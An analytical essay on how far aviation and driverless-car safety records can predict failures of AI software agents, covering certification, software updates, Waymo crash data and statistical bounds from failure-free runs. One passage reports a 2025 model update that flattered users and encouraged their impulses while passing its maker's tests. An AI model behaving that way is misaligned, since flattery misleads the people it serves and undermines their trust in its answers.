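# Where aviation and automated-driving precedents break down for AI software agents

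## What the aviation and driving records show, and what people infer from them

An AI software agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as browsers, code, databases and email. Agents are new, and nobody has a long record of their failures like the records for commercial jets and driverless cars. Jets have made close to a billion departures since 1959, and companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report their crashes to a federal regulator. People who want to judge how often agents will go wrong, and how badly, therefore tend to reason from planes and cars. This analogy holds only as far as agents share the features of aviation and driving that shaped those records.

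Suppose a small shop uses an agent to write invoices from its order book and email them to customers. A *failure* is an action or omission by the system that departs from what its users or operators intended, whether or not it causes harm. An invoice sent to the wrong customer is a failure even if the customer deletes it unread. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, here the 2,000 invoices the agent sends in a month. *Frequency* is the number of failures per unit of exposure, so six wrong invoices in 2,000 is three per thousand. *Severity* is how much harm a failure does when it happens. Most wrong invoices require only an apology, but one that includes another customer's bank details does much more harm.

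Expected harm over a period is exposure times frequency times average severity (H = E × f × s), and the three can move in different directions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives an example from automated cars on US roads. Incidents with injury or property damage fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while miles driven grew about 3.3 times. The number of incidents therefore rose about 1.9 times, and someone who looked only at that number would wrongly conclude that the cars had become less safe per mile.

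### Commercial jets

The longest record is Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which covers Western-built jets from 1959 to 2025. According to Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, Boeing's series shows more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. Dividing each region's accident count by its accident rate and adding the results gives about 285 million departures between 2016 and 2025. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents in those years, or about 0.11 per million departures (one in nine million). Boeing reports that the rate fell 60% from the previous decade, which implies a rate of about 0.27 per million for 2006–2015.

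IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, includes turboprops in its count. Its fatal accident rates are higher but also fell, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) breaks down the accident record by aircraft generation. Each rate below is Airbus' latest ten-year average for that generation.

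| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early automatic flight | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Electronic flight controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

The differences in that column may not all be due to the aircraft. The generations flew in different decades, and pilot training, regulation and airport equipment improved over the same years. Airbus itself gives those improvements part of the credit. It also has an interest in crediting newer aircraft, since its own made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. The breakdown by type of accident is more persuasive, because it shows large drops in the kinds of accident that new equipment targeted. Crashes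 in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground fell 87% from the second generation to the third, which brought navigation displays and terrain warnings. Crashes from loss of control in flight fell 91% from the third to the fourth, which brought protective flight controls.

Accidents also became less severe. Of the 2,219 accidents in Boeing's record since 1959, 645 (29%) were fatal, compared with 31 of 306 (10%) in the last ten years. Better reporting of minor damage could account for some of this drop. Deaths on board per fatal accident averaged 47 over the whole period and 36 in the last decade.

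A single crash can change that last number noticeably. Air India flight 171 crashed in June 2025, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Boeing and Airbus both left it out of their statistics because investigators had not settled the cause by the time the figures were finalized. Boeing counts 67 deaths on board in 2025, while IATA, which includes the crash, counts 394. Including the crash raises Boeing's average for the decade from 36 deaths per fatal accident to 42. In IATA's figures for 2025, the accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights, but deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. Two accidents accounted for more than 77% of those deaths.

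### Light aircraft with electronic displays

Airliners got electronic displays around 1980 and crashed less. About twenty years later, these "glass cockpits" reached small private aircraft, where computer screens replaced separate dials and combined flight instruments, navigation, autopilot and engine monitoring. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, wanted to know whether light aircraft with the screens were safer, and expected that they were.

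The NTSB's study, which the board adopted in March 2010, followed more than 8,000 small piston aeroplanes built between 2002 and 2006, some with glass cockpits and some with conventional instruments, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Study Shows That Introducing "Glass Cockpits" in General Aviation Doesn't Lead...*. Because both groups came from the same model years, the age of the aircraft could not explain a difference between them. AVweb's *NTSB: No Evidence Glass Cockpits Improve Safety* reports that from 2002 to 2008 the glass-cockpit aircraft had fewer accidents in total but a higher rate of fatal ones. The fatal accident rates were 1.03 per 100,000 flight hours with glass cockpits and 0.43 with conventional instruments, a ratio of 2.4.

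Max Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training* compares the new aircraft with the whole fleet of light aircraft, which the NTSB had not done. In 2007 the fleet, which includes some aircraft more than 80 years old, had 6.47 accidents and 1.18 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours. The new aircraft had about half the fleet's overall accident rate. But the fleet's fatal accident rate was only slightly higher than that of new aircraft with glass cockpits, and nearly three times that of new aircraft with dials.

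The data do not establish that the screens caused the higher fatal accident rate, because the two groups did different flying. AVweb reports that the glass-cockpit accidents more often involved weather, terrain or a pilot flying alone, and that the pilots tended to be older, have more hours and hold an instrument rating (the licence to fly in cloud). An hour of night flying in cloud over hills is more dangerous than an hour near the home airfield on a sunny afternoon, but both count equally in a rate per 100,000 hours. As an invented example, suppose the fatal rate is 0.3 in easy conditions and 2.0 in hard ones, whatever the instruments. A group that spends 8% of its hours in hard conditions would then have a rate of 0.44, and a group that spends 43% there would have a rate of 1.03. A difference in use could therefore produce the whole gap, though it would have to be a large difference.

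A follow-up report in 2012 gave some support to this explanation. According to General Aviation News (2012), it found that the display had a "negligible" effect and that the type of aircraft mattered far more. Models certified after 1988 with 200 horsepower or more had an accident rate over 20% higher and a fatal accident rate over 60% higher than comparable older models, in part because their owners probably flew them more at night and in cloud. Simple low-powered aircraft with fixed landing gear had the most accidents and the fewest deaths.

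Better instruments may also encourage pilots to attempt night flights they would otherwise avoid, a possibility neither comparison rules out. The equipment would then contribute to deaths by changing what people use the aircraft for, even if it made each flight a little safer. The NTSB emphasized training, observing that the new cockpits are complex and differ from one aircraft to the next. It asked for equipment-specific training and better tracking of faults. A Flight Safety Foundation review, *No Measurable Improvement*, answered "So far, no" to the question of whether the technology had made light aircraft safer.

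### Driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody at the wheel in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo publishes its crash rates at several levels of severity, alongside estimated rates for human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The crash counts in the last column are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

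| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Crashes, Waymo and expected from humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 and 1,024 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 and 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 and 58 |

The figures in the human column are estimates that depend on several choices by Waymo's researchers. They took police-reported crashes from the counties where the company operates, and state estimates of the miles people drive there. They kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, which excludes freeways. They then weighted the result towards the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes, to match how a company reports on its own fleet. A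 collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Nationally, that choice alone moves the human rate from 1.9 crashes to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

The regulator estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, which favours Waymo, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74% instead of 82%. They did not adjust the other two rows, where doing so would probably widen the gap.

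Waymo staff co-wrote the studies behind the method, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The papers were peer reviewed, and Waymo publishes the list of crashes so that outsiders can repeat the calculations. But Waymo has an interest in favorable results, so an outside check would be stronger evidence than another paper from the same team.

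The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, supplied one in July 2026. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers read reports of 736 public-road crashes from several companies between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police for each. About 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years, and their injury crash rate was 81% lower. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own. The local results vary more. In San Francisco, IIHS found a rate 35% lower, while Waymo's table shows injury crashes 90% lower. Both figures can be right because they measure different outcomes, but the gap suggests that the choice of outcome and benchmark matters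 a lot in a dense city. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, based on few crashes.

IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company releases its driverless mileage. The underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, says in its abstract that its method of reading each report is unsustainable as fleets grow.

Waymo's crashes also look less severe than those of human drivers. About 1.6% of its injury crashes involved a serious injury or a death, against 5.7% in the human benchmark. That 1.6% is only three crashes, and chance alone could have produced three when eight or nine were expected, but even nine would put the share just under 5%, still below the benchmark. Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, told Claims Journal, in *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), that the cars get into "less egregious types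 of crashes" and have never run off the road into trees.

The mix of crash types has changed too. Over Waymo's miles, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the human total and nearly half of Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on automated driving systems (ADS), states that a crash type whose rate falls by more than the total becomes a smaller share of the remaining crashes. Other drivers seem to cause most of the remaining rear-end crashes. IIHS found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into Waymo cars from behind 40% less often.

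The data can't yet show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Americans die on the road at a rate of roughly one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles. That is too few to tell whether a lower count reflects safer driving or luck, so Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes.

### Does experience bring failures down?

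People usually conclude from these records that failure rates fall with experience and that the remaining failures need not be worse. The jet records support both conclusions. Light aircraft show that the remaining failures can be worse, since the group with fewer accidents had the higher rate of fatal ones, whatever the cause.

The driving record supports the first finding less than most people assume. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for humans at 7.14 million miles, in October 2023. By June 2026 the figures were 0.67 and 3.77. Waymo's rate had risen by about 60%. The human benchmark had risen by a third because Waymo had moved into other cities and changed how it weights the comparison. Waymo's rate stayed around 80 to 85% below the benchmark, so the totals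 don't show it pulling further ahead of human drivers with practice. They do show that it kept its lead while its mileage grew 38-fold in new places, which is perhaps more useful to know. They can't show whether any one software release improved on the last, because Waymo pools all its releases to have enough data for statistics.

Other measures of progress are also weak. The fall from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles between 2024 and 2025 relies on mileage estimated by scaling up from Waymo's milestones. It also coincides with an amendment to the federal reporting order that stopped requiring companies to log the most minor scrapes, so part of the fall may come from the change in reporting rules. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the count of automated-car incidents rises slightly over the years and the rate per million California miles falls slightly,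 but neither trend differs reliably from a flat line.

Jets are the better evidence, and for them "experience" means finding out why aircraft crashed and then changing the aircraft or the training. The accident rate fell because of those changes, and flying more hours did not by itself make the aircraft safer. Manufacturers fitted terrain warnings after crews had flown into hillsides, and airlines changed how crews work together after investigators had traced accidents to the way captains and co-pilots talked to each other.

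### Who carries the comparison over to AI

Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022 and has also worked at OpenAI, used driving to explain why AI products arrive later than their demonstrations suggest. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the process a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, 99% is the second, and 99.9% is the third. He said each nine takes the same amount of work, and guessed that the team got through two or three in his five years at Tesla. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, by the blogger strangecosmos, reprints the passages at length.

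The failure rate after n nines is 10⁻ⁿ, so under Karpathy's rule each equal portion of work removes nine tenths of the remaining failures. The safety record of jets allows a rough check. In 1959 about 99.9965% of departures ended without a fatal accident, which is about four and a half nines, and the latest decade is at about seven. The industry gained nearly one of those two and a half nines in the first ten years, and after 1969 each further nine took about thirty years. Either the industry worked more slowly after the first decade or the later nines took more work. The record doesn't contradict Karpathy's rule, because the rule concerns effort, which nobody has measured, but the rule can't predict when the next nine will arrive.

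Karpathy thinks mistakes are about as serious in software as in driving, casual projects aside, but that the worst software failures could be worse. A driving failure may injure someone; with software, he said, it is "almost unbounded how terrible something could be", citing the leak of hundreds of millions of Social Security numbers. He also warned that remote staff support driverless cars, though he said he did not know the specifics of Waymo. Waymo's response to the general criticism is that its staff give the car information and that an outside audit has confirmed the system is autonomous. Either way, the driving record reflects the software and its support staff together, on streets the company chose.

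In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), Alyssa Vance used driving and aviation to explain why AI was advancing quickly in text and images while driverless cars seemed stuck in testing. She argued that benchmarks measure average performance, whereas driving requires AI to match people in the worst case. If a US driver makes 100 decisions a mile and there is one death per 100 million miles, a fatal error occurs about once in ten billion decisions. The same calculation for pilots, with 100 chances to crash per flight, gives about one in a billion. By her account, a very good text model at the time was 99.997% reliable, or made three errors in 100,000.

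These are rough estimates, as Vance herself noted, and replies to her post identified their weak point. A driver does not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. Most of the decisions are small, and the driver corrects a bad one with the next. Commenters also pointed out that roads, cockpits and surgical routines have been redesigned for a century around the mistakes people make, so some of the reliability in her estimates comes from engineers and institutions. One commenter asked whether pilots who crash on purpose should count against human reliability, and Vance answered that intentional killing resembles misalignment (an AI system pursuing the wrong aims) more than error. The part of her post that has held up best is its closing worry that engineering of this kind may produce AI that is almost always safe but still fails catastrophically in conditions nobody foresaw. Her description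 of driverless cars as a permanent prototype has held up less well.

Missy Cummings, who had designed unmanned systems for 20 years and then advised the US road-safety regulator, took lessons from cars to AI in general in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* in 2023. Her claim was that language models and driving software work on the same principle, a statistical guess about what comes next, and so should fail in related ways. She drew five lessons:

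- Automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, where it lies hidden until something triggers it.
- The failures are hard to foresee. Cars brake hard for no visible reason, and by May 2022 the regulator had 758 complaints of this about two Tesla models.
- A statistical guess is a poor substitute for judgment when information runs short. A robotaxi from the company Cruise stopped halfway through a left turn in June 2022, and an oncoming car hit it.
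- Models need maintenance. In March 2023 another Cruise car drove into an articulated bus because its software had assumed the length of an ordinary one.
- Failures spread through the surrounding system. Twenty Cruise cars lost their connection at once and jammed a street.

Some of this is out of date. Cummings wrote that driverless cars had about twice the rear-end collisions of human drivers, but later IIHS figures for Waymo show the opposite. She also wrote that a language model may give you nonsense while a car can kill you. That contrast was fair when language models only produced text, but it doesn't fit an agent that can send payments and delete databases. Her fourth and fifth lessons apply better to agents because they concern how organisations keep a system up to date and what happens when many copies stop together. She concluded that regulators should set operating boundaries for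 AI systems and issue permits, and should not leave companies to police themselves.

### The argument in five premises

None of the three makes the full argument from planes and cars to agents. Karpathy expects a steady decline, Vance provides the human standard that a machine has to meet, and Cummings claims that the systems are alike underneath. The optimistic version of the full argument needs five premises.

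1. The design is stable. The system that earned the record is the system that will run next year, or differs from it only in ways that someone has checked.
2. The operating conditions are bounded. Future work looks like the work already in the record.
3. Nobody chooses the situations in order to cause failure.
4. Somebody counts the serious failures and explains them.
5. The harm of one failure has a cap.

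People infer from these records that AI agents will fail less often as use grows, and that the harm from the remaining failures will stay within a familiar range.

Aviation and driving meet the premises fairly well, for reasons outside the technology. A regulator approves each aircraft design under a type certificate, and later changes need approval too. A driverless car works within its operational design domain, a stated set of roads, weather and speeds. Public boards investigate air accidents. A crash can kill people on board and people it hits, but the number of seats limits deaths on board. The records meet the third premise partly by definition, since Boeing doesn't count sabotage, hijacking, terrorism or military action as accidents. Waymo's rates pool many software releases, however, so they only partly meet the first premise.

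The first three premises allow a past failure rate to predict a future one. If a system runs n times without a failure, and every run resembles the next, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 correct invoices in a row, the shop can put its agent's error rate below one in a thousand. That bound no longer holds if the supplier changes the model behind the agent, the shop starts using the agent for payroll, or a fraudster writes an order to fool it, because the new runs don't resemble the first 3,000.

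The count of failures is reliable only if the fourth premise holds, because an invoice that goes astray unnoticed is recorded as a success. The premise also explains why failure rates decline. Aviation became safer as people repaired faults, which required knowing what caused them.

The fifth inference concerns only severity, and Karpathy, who otherwise relies on the comparison, rejects this inference for software. Even if the other four held for agents and failures became rarer every year, that would not limit the harm a single failure could do. An agent that fails a tenth as often but does twenty times the damage per failure causes twice the expected harm.

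## Certified designs and frequently updated models

The first of the five premises, a stable design, holds fairly well for airliners. Their designs change often, but a regulator reviews the changes. A supplier can replace the model behind an agent several times a year without any regulator's approval, and much of the evidence about the old version then doesn't apply to the new one.

### How an airliner design wins approval

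In the United States, a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers only the design. The manufacturer must also prove that its factory can reproduce the design faithfully, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the FAA can revoke (National Academies, *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation*, 2024).

The manufacturer lists what each of the aircraft's systems (flight controls, instruments, software and so on) does and works out what would happen if it failed. It then puts each of these "failure conditions" into one of five hazard classes, and the class determines how often the condition may occur. The limits in the table come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide to meeting the safety rules.

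| Hazard class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller margins, heavier crew workload, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew that can't be relied on to cope | About 1 in 10 million |
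| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

A catastrophic condition must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen even once in the combined life of every aircraft of the type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that combined life at 100 million to a billion flights averaging about 90 minutes, which leads to a limit of roughly one occurrence per billion flight hours.

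The limit applies to each catastrophic condition separately, and an aircraft has many. It also excludes crashes in which the equipment worked. Boeing's figures for the latest decade show one fatal accident per nine million departures, or about one per 13.5 million hours if flights average 90 minutes. That rate is about 70 times one in a billion, but it doesn't mean that manufacturers are missing the target.

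The FAA generally considers a purely numerical safety case insufficient, because the probabilities that go into it are uncertain. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions for physically implausible failures. Complex software has too many possible states to list, let alone test, so manufacturers follow a development process that becomes stricter as the hazard class rises. Engineers write down what the software must do, connect each function to one of those requirements, and verify that the finished software meets them.

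### Certified designs change too

Manufacturers can change a certified design under the US regulations in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and the FAA can accept a method for approving such changes before it sees any data. Every other change is major, apart from some special categories such as noise. For a major change, the manufacturer must supply data and show that both the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules. If the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold, the change counts as significant, and the manufacturer generally has to meet current rules rather than older ones it could otherwise have used. A sufficiently extensive change needs a new type certificate under eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*.

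The procedure depends on the quality of the review. The Boeing 737 MAX was an update of a jet that airlines had flown since the 1960s. Boeing gave it new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. According to Fortune (2020), Boeing wanted the MAX to feel exactly like the previous family of 737s. The FAA approved the design in 2017. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that a Lion Air MAX crashed after takeoff from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after takeoff from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both times, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down.

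One failure had led to a catastrophe, which certification is supposed to rule out. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, studied how the design had passed certification and published its findings as *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports the panel's finding that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and had only "limited involvement" in overseeing it. Insurance Journal (2019) adds that the FAA had assigned too few specialists, and that Boeing put "undue pressures" on employees who held FAA authority to approve design changes.

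In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and concluded that the result could be catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also found that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. The FAA grounded the fleet until late 2020. Its review of the redesign, FAA (2022), addressed MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and how much control it had over the tail.

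The long flight record of the older 737s did not show that MCAS was safe on the MAX, because none of those flights had used the system in the form installed on the MAX.

An Airbus software update went wrong with much less harm. On October 30, 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down in clear air at 35,000 feet and lost about 100 feet. Twenty-two of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of the accident board's records. Airbus's engineers suspected a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Version L104 of its software was vulnerable to radiation on one type of hardware. Airbus told airlines that every earlier version for that hardware was unaffected, and EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, acknowledged that a software update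 had introduced the weakness.

Airbus blamed solar flares. SIDC, a Belgian solar research centre, reports that no solar proton storm was under way at the time and that most specialists think a single cosmic ray was the more likely cause. In July 2026 EASA still called the computer only a "possible contributing factor".

On November 28, 2025, EASA and the FAA ordered airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before carrying passengers again. Around 6,000 aircraft potentially needed to change versions, and Airbus (2025) reported on December 1 that fewer than 100 were still waiting. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that American finished its 209 aircraft by Saturday morning, while JetBlue still had 50 of 150 on the ground on Sunday afternoon. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) keeps the ban on L104 but allows later versions that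 Airbus has cleared.

Airbus could reverse the update because it knew which aircraft ran which version and still had an earlier one that it trusted.

### Driverless cars update first and recall later

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal road-safety regulator oversees recalls afterwards. Waymo can therefore install a new release of its driving software without the kind of review that an airliner's flight software gets, although some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars. If the release has a safety defect, Waymo files a recall and sends the cars a corrected version.

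Waymo recalled 444 cars in February 2024, after two of them hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. It recalled 672 in June 2024, after one drove into a utility pole, and 1,212 in May 2025 over low-speed collisions with gates and chains. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites the recall of about 3,000 cars that the regulator disclosed in December 2025, over software that could let a car pass a stopped school bus. The Austin school district said it had counted five such violations in November, after Waymo told it that software updates dealt with the problem.

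A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so this fault would barely affect the crash rates in Waymo's published comparison until a child was hurt, however many miles the fleet drove.

### How often an agent changes

A *model version* is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. A supplier can replace the model version in a product without changing the product's name.

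The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* divides AI for aircraft into two kinds. *Learned AI* doesn't change in service. A manufacturer may collect data in flight and retrain the model, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again before it is installed, which limits how often the manufacturer can update it. *Learning AI* keeps changing while it operates. Nobody can approve each version, so any assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, and the FAA still treats how to do that as a research topic.

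Most agents use learned AI, meaning their weights stay the same while they work, but they lack the compulsory check on each new version. Even in aviation, the check for retrained models is unfinished. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes how regulators are still writing guidance and how retraining raises new questions. Some agents also keep notes on past tasks and read them before the next one, which makes them closer to learning AI than their fixed weights suggest.

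AI companies release new models much more often than manufacturers release new aircraft. The testing company Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks, the last on November 18, 2026. Not every release replaces an older model, since companies sell models of several sizes and prices side by side, but a customer who always wants the best one will still switch often.

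An agent can also change while its model stays the same. The supplier may rewrite the standing instructions that the model reads before every task, or add a tool. The shop's owner may let the invoicing agent issue refunds, which gives it a new way to lose money without any change to the weights. Aviation rules automatically treat a change as significant if it invalidates the assumptions behind an approval, but the shop's owner can make such a change by ticking a box.

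New versions of a model sometimes lose safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. Training had included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI concluded that the update's changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well in offline tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for flattery, and it went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

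Performance can also drop without a new version. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three faults in the systems running its Claude models worsened their answers on and off during August and early September 2025. In the worst hour, a routing fault sent 16% of the requests for one model to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic's own evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting.

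These two incidents, which companies chose to write up, can't show how common such regressions are. They show that a worse version can pass its maker's tests, just as MCAS passed certification and L104 reached airliners.

### What a run without failures proves

If an agent fails each task independently with probability p, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this chance to 5% gives pn ≈ 3, so the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n tasks without a failure is about 3/n.

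The 0.1% bound that the shop gets from its 3,000 correct invoices is easy to overinterpret, because an agent that gets one invoice in 2,000 wrong would still have a 22% chance of processing all 3,000 correctly.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same formula to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Some other comparisons in the study need up to hundreds of billions of miles, according to its abstract, which Schneier reprints in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million, but they are spread over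 many software releases, so no single release has come near that figure.

Airliners need a much lower failure rate, one per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing cannot establish a rate that low. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still take 114 years, and the 3/n rule requires three times as many hours.

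In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a record without failures predicts. If you start out knowing nothing about a system and consider every failure rate equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). The chance is one half for another t hours and one in eleven for another 10t hours. If the shop's owner knows nothing about the agent except that it has processed 3,000 invoices correctly, the chance that the next 3,000 will all be right is about one half.

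Airliners do better than these odds because engineers have examined the design and have reasons to believe that it contains no serious fault. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if the engineers are 95% confident that the system has no faults, then n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely.

Nearly all the strength of that prediction comes from what the engineers knew about the design before the test. This can be shown with a calculation that assumes the system is either perfect or has an unknown constant failure rate, and uses the least favourable rate. If the engineers start out 95% confident that the system is perfect, the chance of it surviving ten times as long as the test is at least 96%. With 50% initial confidence, the chance falls to about 60%, and starting from ignorance it is 9%. The test hours are the same in all three cases.

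The tenfold gain also lets a new aircraft type build up its record gradually. Only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so engineers need confidence in perhaps 100,000 hours of flight, which 10,000 hours of testing can supply. The first year's flying then provides evidence for the larger fleet of the second year, and so on. The method relies on the future resembling the past, and Bloomfield and Rushby list software updates among the things that can break it.

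According to the FAA, engineers can normally trace each part of a design to a requirement. They can't do this for an agent's machine-learning model, because no requirement describes the arithmetic its weights perform. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the understanding needed for confidence in a design before testing is currently infeasible for AI, so any estimate of an agent's reliability has to rest on test results alone.

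Testing is good enough for many jobs. A shop can tolerate one wrong invoice in a thousand, and a few thousand test cases can establish that an agent meets that rate. Testing is not enough for failures that must almost never happen, such as a payroll agent publishing everyone's salary, because showing that they are rare enough would take far more test cases than are available.

### How much evidence survives a new version

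Suppose the old version of the shop's agent completed n tasks without a failure and the new version has completed m. Without an assumption connecting the two versions, only the m tasks count, and the upper bound on the new version's failure rate is 3/m. Suppose also that the new version fails at most k times as often as the old one. If the new rate is p, the old rate was at least p/k, so the chance of both clean runs is at most e^(−p(m + n/k)). The bound becomes 3/(m + n/k), so each old task counts as 1/k of a new one.

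The table applies this to 3,000 correct invoices from the old version and 200 from the new.

| Assumption about the new version | Value of the 3,000 old invoices | 95% bound on the new failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the old one | 3,000 | 0.09% |
| At most twice as bad | 1,500 | 0.18% |
| At most ten times as bad | 300 | 0.6% |
| At most a hundred times as bad | 30 | 1.3% |
| No assumption | 0 | 1.5% |

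Much depends on who can vouch for k, and aviation's process for approving changes is in effect a way to do that. The manufacturer must show which areas a change affects, and engineers design aircraft in separated parts so that a fault in one doesn't spread to others. A new version of the elevator software therefore doesn't affect the landing gear, whose record still applies. The 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when the effects of a change are misjudged.

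A model's weights have no such partitions. Training that improves a model's coding can alter how it writes emails, and no inspection can show that its emails are unaffected. The 3/n reasoning also applies to a maker's history of harmless updates. After four releases in a row without a serious regression, the chance of one in the next release could still be as high as 53%. After twenty, it could be as high as 14%. Both figures assume that the next release is made in much the same way as the earlier ones.

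Frequent switching also limits how much evidence the shop can gather about any one version. If the shop changed models every two weeks, each version would send fewer than 1,000 invoices, and even with no errors, the upper bound on its error rate would not fall below 0.3%.

### Ways to keep the evidence

The simplest answer is for the customer to keep using the same version of the model. Many suppliers sell dated snapshots, whose weights they promise not to alter, and a customer who stays on one can build up a record much as an airline does. But fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour, because faults can arise in the systems around the model, as they did in the Anthropic incident. Suppliers also retire old snapshots, so the customer must eventually move to a version with no record in that job. Until then, the customer misses the fixes in newer versions.

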